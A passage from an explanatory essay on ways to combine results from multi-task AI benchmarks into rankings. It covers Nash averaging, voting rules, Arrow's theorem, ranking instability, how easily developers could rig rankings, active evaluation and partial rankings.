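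The method can also give most of the data no weight. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, applied it to eight programs on 54 Atari games. Four programs tied for first, and only four games had any weight. Adding a human player and a random one produced a different four-way tie based on four games, only one of which had counted before. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first on every task but one. Nash averaging gave that task 86.5 per cent of the weight, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

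Designers who selected algorithms by Nash average would therefore concentrate on the few tasks where the leading algorithms do worst. This could draw attention to a neglected skill, such as bargaining, but designers could also waste years on a badly made game.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control of the weights away from the user and depends on the quality of its data. Its ratings can also change abruptly. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the results moves a player from a three-way tie to clear last place. The method is also hard to extend to mixed-motive games with many players. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an earlier extension did not guarantee that ratings would stay the same when copies were added, and proposes a rating method that does.

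### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues recommend treating each task as a voter that ranks the algorithms, then combining the rankings with a voting rule, so the tasks' scores don't need a common scale. Scores in the Atari game Skiing, for example, are all below −10,000 and would outweigh those from other games in a plain average, but with voting, Skiing counts the same as any other game.

The rules differ in what they guarantee. Here are five of the nine that Lanctot and colleagues compared:

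| Rule | What it does | Always picks an algorithm that beats every rival head to head | Unaffected by near-copies of an algorithm | Two sets of tasks with the same winner keep it when merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | No | No | Yes |
| Borda | Gives a point for every rival outranked on each task | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Counts the rivals an algorithm beats on most tasks | Yes | No | No |
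| Ranked pairs | Accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Finds the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the margins of victory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a method that avoids the conflict between these properties by sometimes returning a set of probabilities instead of a single winner.

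On Atari, the eight programs finished in a different order in each of the 54 games, but a program called Rainbow came first under all nine rules. Only A3C moved relative to the others, coming second under plurality and fifth under Borda. A3C won many games outright, and plurality counts only outright wins, so designers working to that rule have a reason to build specialists.

Of these five rules, only ranked pairs and maximal lotteries protect against copied algorithms, and none protects against copied tasks. In the two-task example, A and B have one vote each, and copying task 1 lets A win two votes to one. Lanctot and colleagues prefer that copied tasks count, because evaluators can then give extra votes to the tasks they consider important.

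They also tested voting on Diplomacy, a mixed-motive game in which seven players form and break alliances. They took records of 31,049 games between people, used most of them to rank the players, and then predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000 from that ranking. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The Copeland voting rule made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but the Borda voting rule made significantly more.

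### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a cycle among language models answering questions on formal logic, with three metrics as the voters. Lower numbers are better for time and length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
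| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model is ranked first, another beats it on two of the three metrics.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. With at least three candidates and two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions:

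- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two, not on where they place anyone else.
- **No dictator:** no single voter always decides the result.

Benchmarks that use win rates give up independence, meaning that the relative ranking of two models can depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, demonstrate this by adding a fourth model to a comparison of three models on nine tasks.

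| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 start out tied with ten wins each. Then a new model is added. Model 2 beats it on all nine tasks but model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of models 1 and 2 on each task hasn't changed. A company could exploit this by entering a weak model just to push a rival down.

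The theorem covers only rules based on rankings, so it doesn't apply to averaging scores, but averaging again requires a common scale. A rule based on rankings can still work if the most awkward sets of rankings don't come up. Gordienko and colleagues checked 198,702 combinations of subjects, models and metrics from MMLU, a language-model benchmark with questions on 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

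Consistency depended heavily on the metrics. With three versions of accuracy, the rankings were always consistent, but with one version of accuracy plus time and length, only 81 per cent were. Voting therefore produces consistent rankings most often when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, although there is then the least need to combine them.

### Does variety make rankings unstable?

Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks with more varied tasks had less stable rankings. They define diversity as disagreement between tasks. For n tasks and m models,

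Diversity = 1 − 12S / [n² × (m³ − m)]

Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If every task gives the same ranking, the totals are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. Unrelated rankings give nearly equal totals and a diversity close to 1.

Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking can change when the order of the models on each task stays the same. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some correct answers in each task with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but shouldn't change their order. For benchmarks that use win rates, they started with the top fifth of the models and added some others. In both cases, they searched for the changes that reversed the order of the most pairs of models.

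| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. They also included two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores. If the correlations include these extreme cases, they may overstate how closely diversity and sensitivity are related among real benchmarks.

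Part of the result is unavoidable. Changing the tasks' weights cannot alter the overall ranking if every task ranks the models in the same order, but when the tasks disagree, as with A and B, the weights determine which model leads. A benchmark with only task 1 would be stable, but only because it would not measure what B does well.

It is also debatable whether the changes to the tasks were irrelevant. The search could replace nearly all of a task's answers, almost removing the task from the average. Nearly removing the only bargaining game from a set of cooperative games, for example, would change what the benchmark measures. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of each task's answers unchanged, the share of reversed pairs in OpenLLM fell from 54 to 13 per cent.

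Their measure of diversity can't distinguish tasks that test different skills from tasks with noisy results, and a benchmark of random scores counts as the most diverse. Adding asymmetric bargaining games, as Stastny and colleagues propose, differs from adding noise, even if both raise measured diversity.

The study is therefore a strong reason not to publish a single average for a varied benchmark as if the weights didn't matter. Since the instability comes mostly from combining the results into one ranking, the study is a much weaker reason to avoid varied benchmarks.

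### How much of a benchmark a cheat must train on

Aggregation rules also differ in how easily a developer can cheat them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer who trains a model on some of the test sets. They assume the model then scores perfectly on those and the same as before on the rest. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of test sets the developer would have to train it on for it to rank first. The table gives the median of that number across 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

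| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An average score is easy to game because large gains on a few tests can offset mediocre results on the rest. A model has to beat its rivals on many tests to top a ranking by win rate.

The typical model is far from first place, though, and the models near the top may be a greater worry. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough to move three of the 22 models into first place under an average, and one under a win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks would be enough for 0.98 per cent of models under an average, 0.49 per cent under a win rate and 0.33 per cent under pairwise majority. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so a win rate has no clear advantage over pairwise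 majority for these models.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that, when the ranking uses a win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software found exact answers for both benchmarks.

Cheating would probably work less well in practice than they assume, since training on leaked answers may raise scores only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. But the same arithmetic applies to honest work. If models are ranked by average score, a developer can climb the ranking by improving a model's few very weak subjects, while ranking by win rate gives more reason to improve in all subjects.

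HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, has used both rules. It began with win rates because its metrics had different scales. Its new version in 2025 used average scores instead, because win rates depended on which models were compared and could change with small differences in score. According to Gordienko and colleagues' results, the switch to averages probably made the ranking easier to rig.

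### Ranking agents with fewer tests

Testing every agent on every task in a varied benchmark is expensive. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding the ranking with fewer tests. In each round, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The researchers measured the share of agent pairs that each method ranked in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds.

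They first generated synthetic data for eight agents and 50 tasks, in which each task's ranking varied at random from a known true ranking. They then simulated tests of eight agents on 57 Atari games, using published averages and spreads of scores.

| Method | Invented data, tasks mostly agree | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |

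Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts the agents' ratings to reduce disagreement with the results of individual comparisons. Plain averaging was the best of the three on the invented data and by far the worst on Atari. Nash averaging did badly on both. When the agents' rankings varied more across the invented tasks, choosing tasks that together represented the range of rankings was the quickest way to find the top three agents.

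Atari has no true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues used the one that disagreed least with the rankings from individual games. That method is itself a voting rule, so the comparison was not neutral. Plain averaging uses a different definition of "best", which may account for some of its 26 per cent error. Active evaluation can reduce the amount of evaluation needed to find a ranking, but someone still has to decide which ranking to look for.

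### Publishing scores without a ranking

Benchmark designers could avoid choosing a rule for combining scores by publishing every score and no overall rank. Readers would see that A is better at task 1 and B at task 2. Someone who cares mostly about task 1 could choose A, and researchers would have a reason to keep developing both. The separate scores would also show a very low score on a single game, which an average can hide.

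One compromise is to rank only the clear cases and leave other pairs unranked, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) proposes for optimisation algorithms. The simplest version puts one algorithm above another only if it is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. This version becomes less useful as the number of tests grows. If two algorithms are equally likely to win each of ten independent tests, the chance that either wins all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, so most such pairs would remain unranked.

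*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* observes that established benchmarking methods are usually meant to produce a complete ranking. Zhang and Hardt attribute the popularity of multi-task benchmarks to the difficulty of measuring progress consistently when separate benchmarks give different rankings. A single number also makes it easier for reviewers and funders to choose between algorithms. Developers have a commercial reason to want a ranking too, because higher-ranked models are more widely adopted, according to evidence cited by Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues.

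If a benchmark has no official ranking, readers can still average its scores, and authors can emphasize the score on which their algorithm does best. Many different people then choose the weights instead of the benchmark's designer, and they may not explain their choices. If the designer publishes the separate scores and a ranking with stated weights, readers can at least check how much the order depends on those weights.

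Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues suggest reporting a shortlist when a full ranking would be misleading. If majority voting produces a consistent ranking, the designer reports it. If it doesn't, but one algorithm beats every other, the designer reports that winner. Otherwise, the designer reports the smallest group whose members all beat every algorithm outside it, along with the conflicting results inside the group.

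They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine learning problems. Forty had a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. Eighteen of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that left out at least one algorithm. People still need to decide what matters most to them when choosing from a shortlist. Someone who mainly wants accuracy, for example, can take the most accurate algorithm on it.
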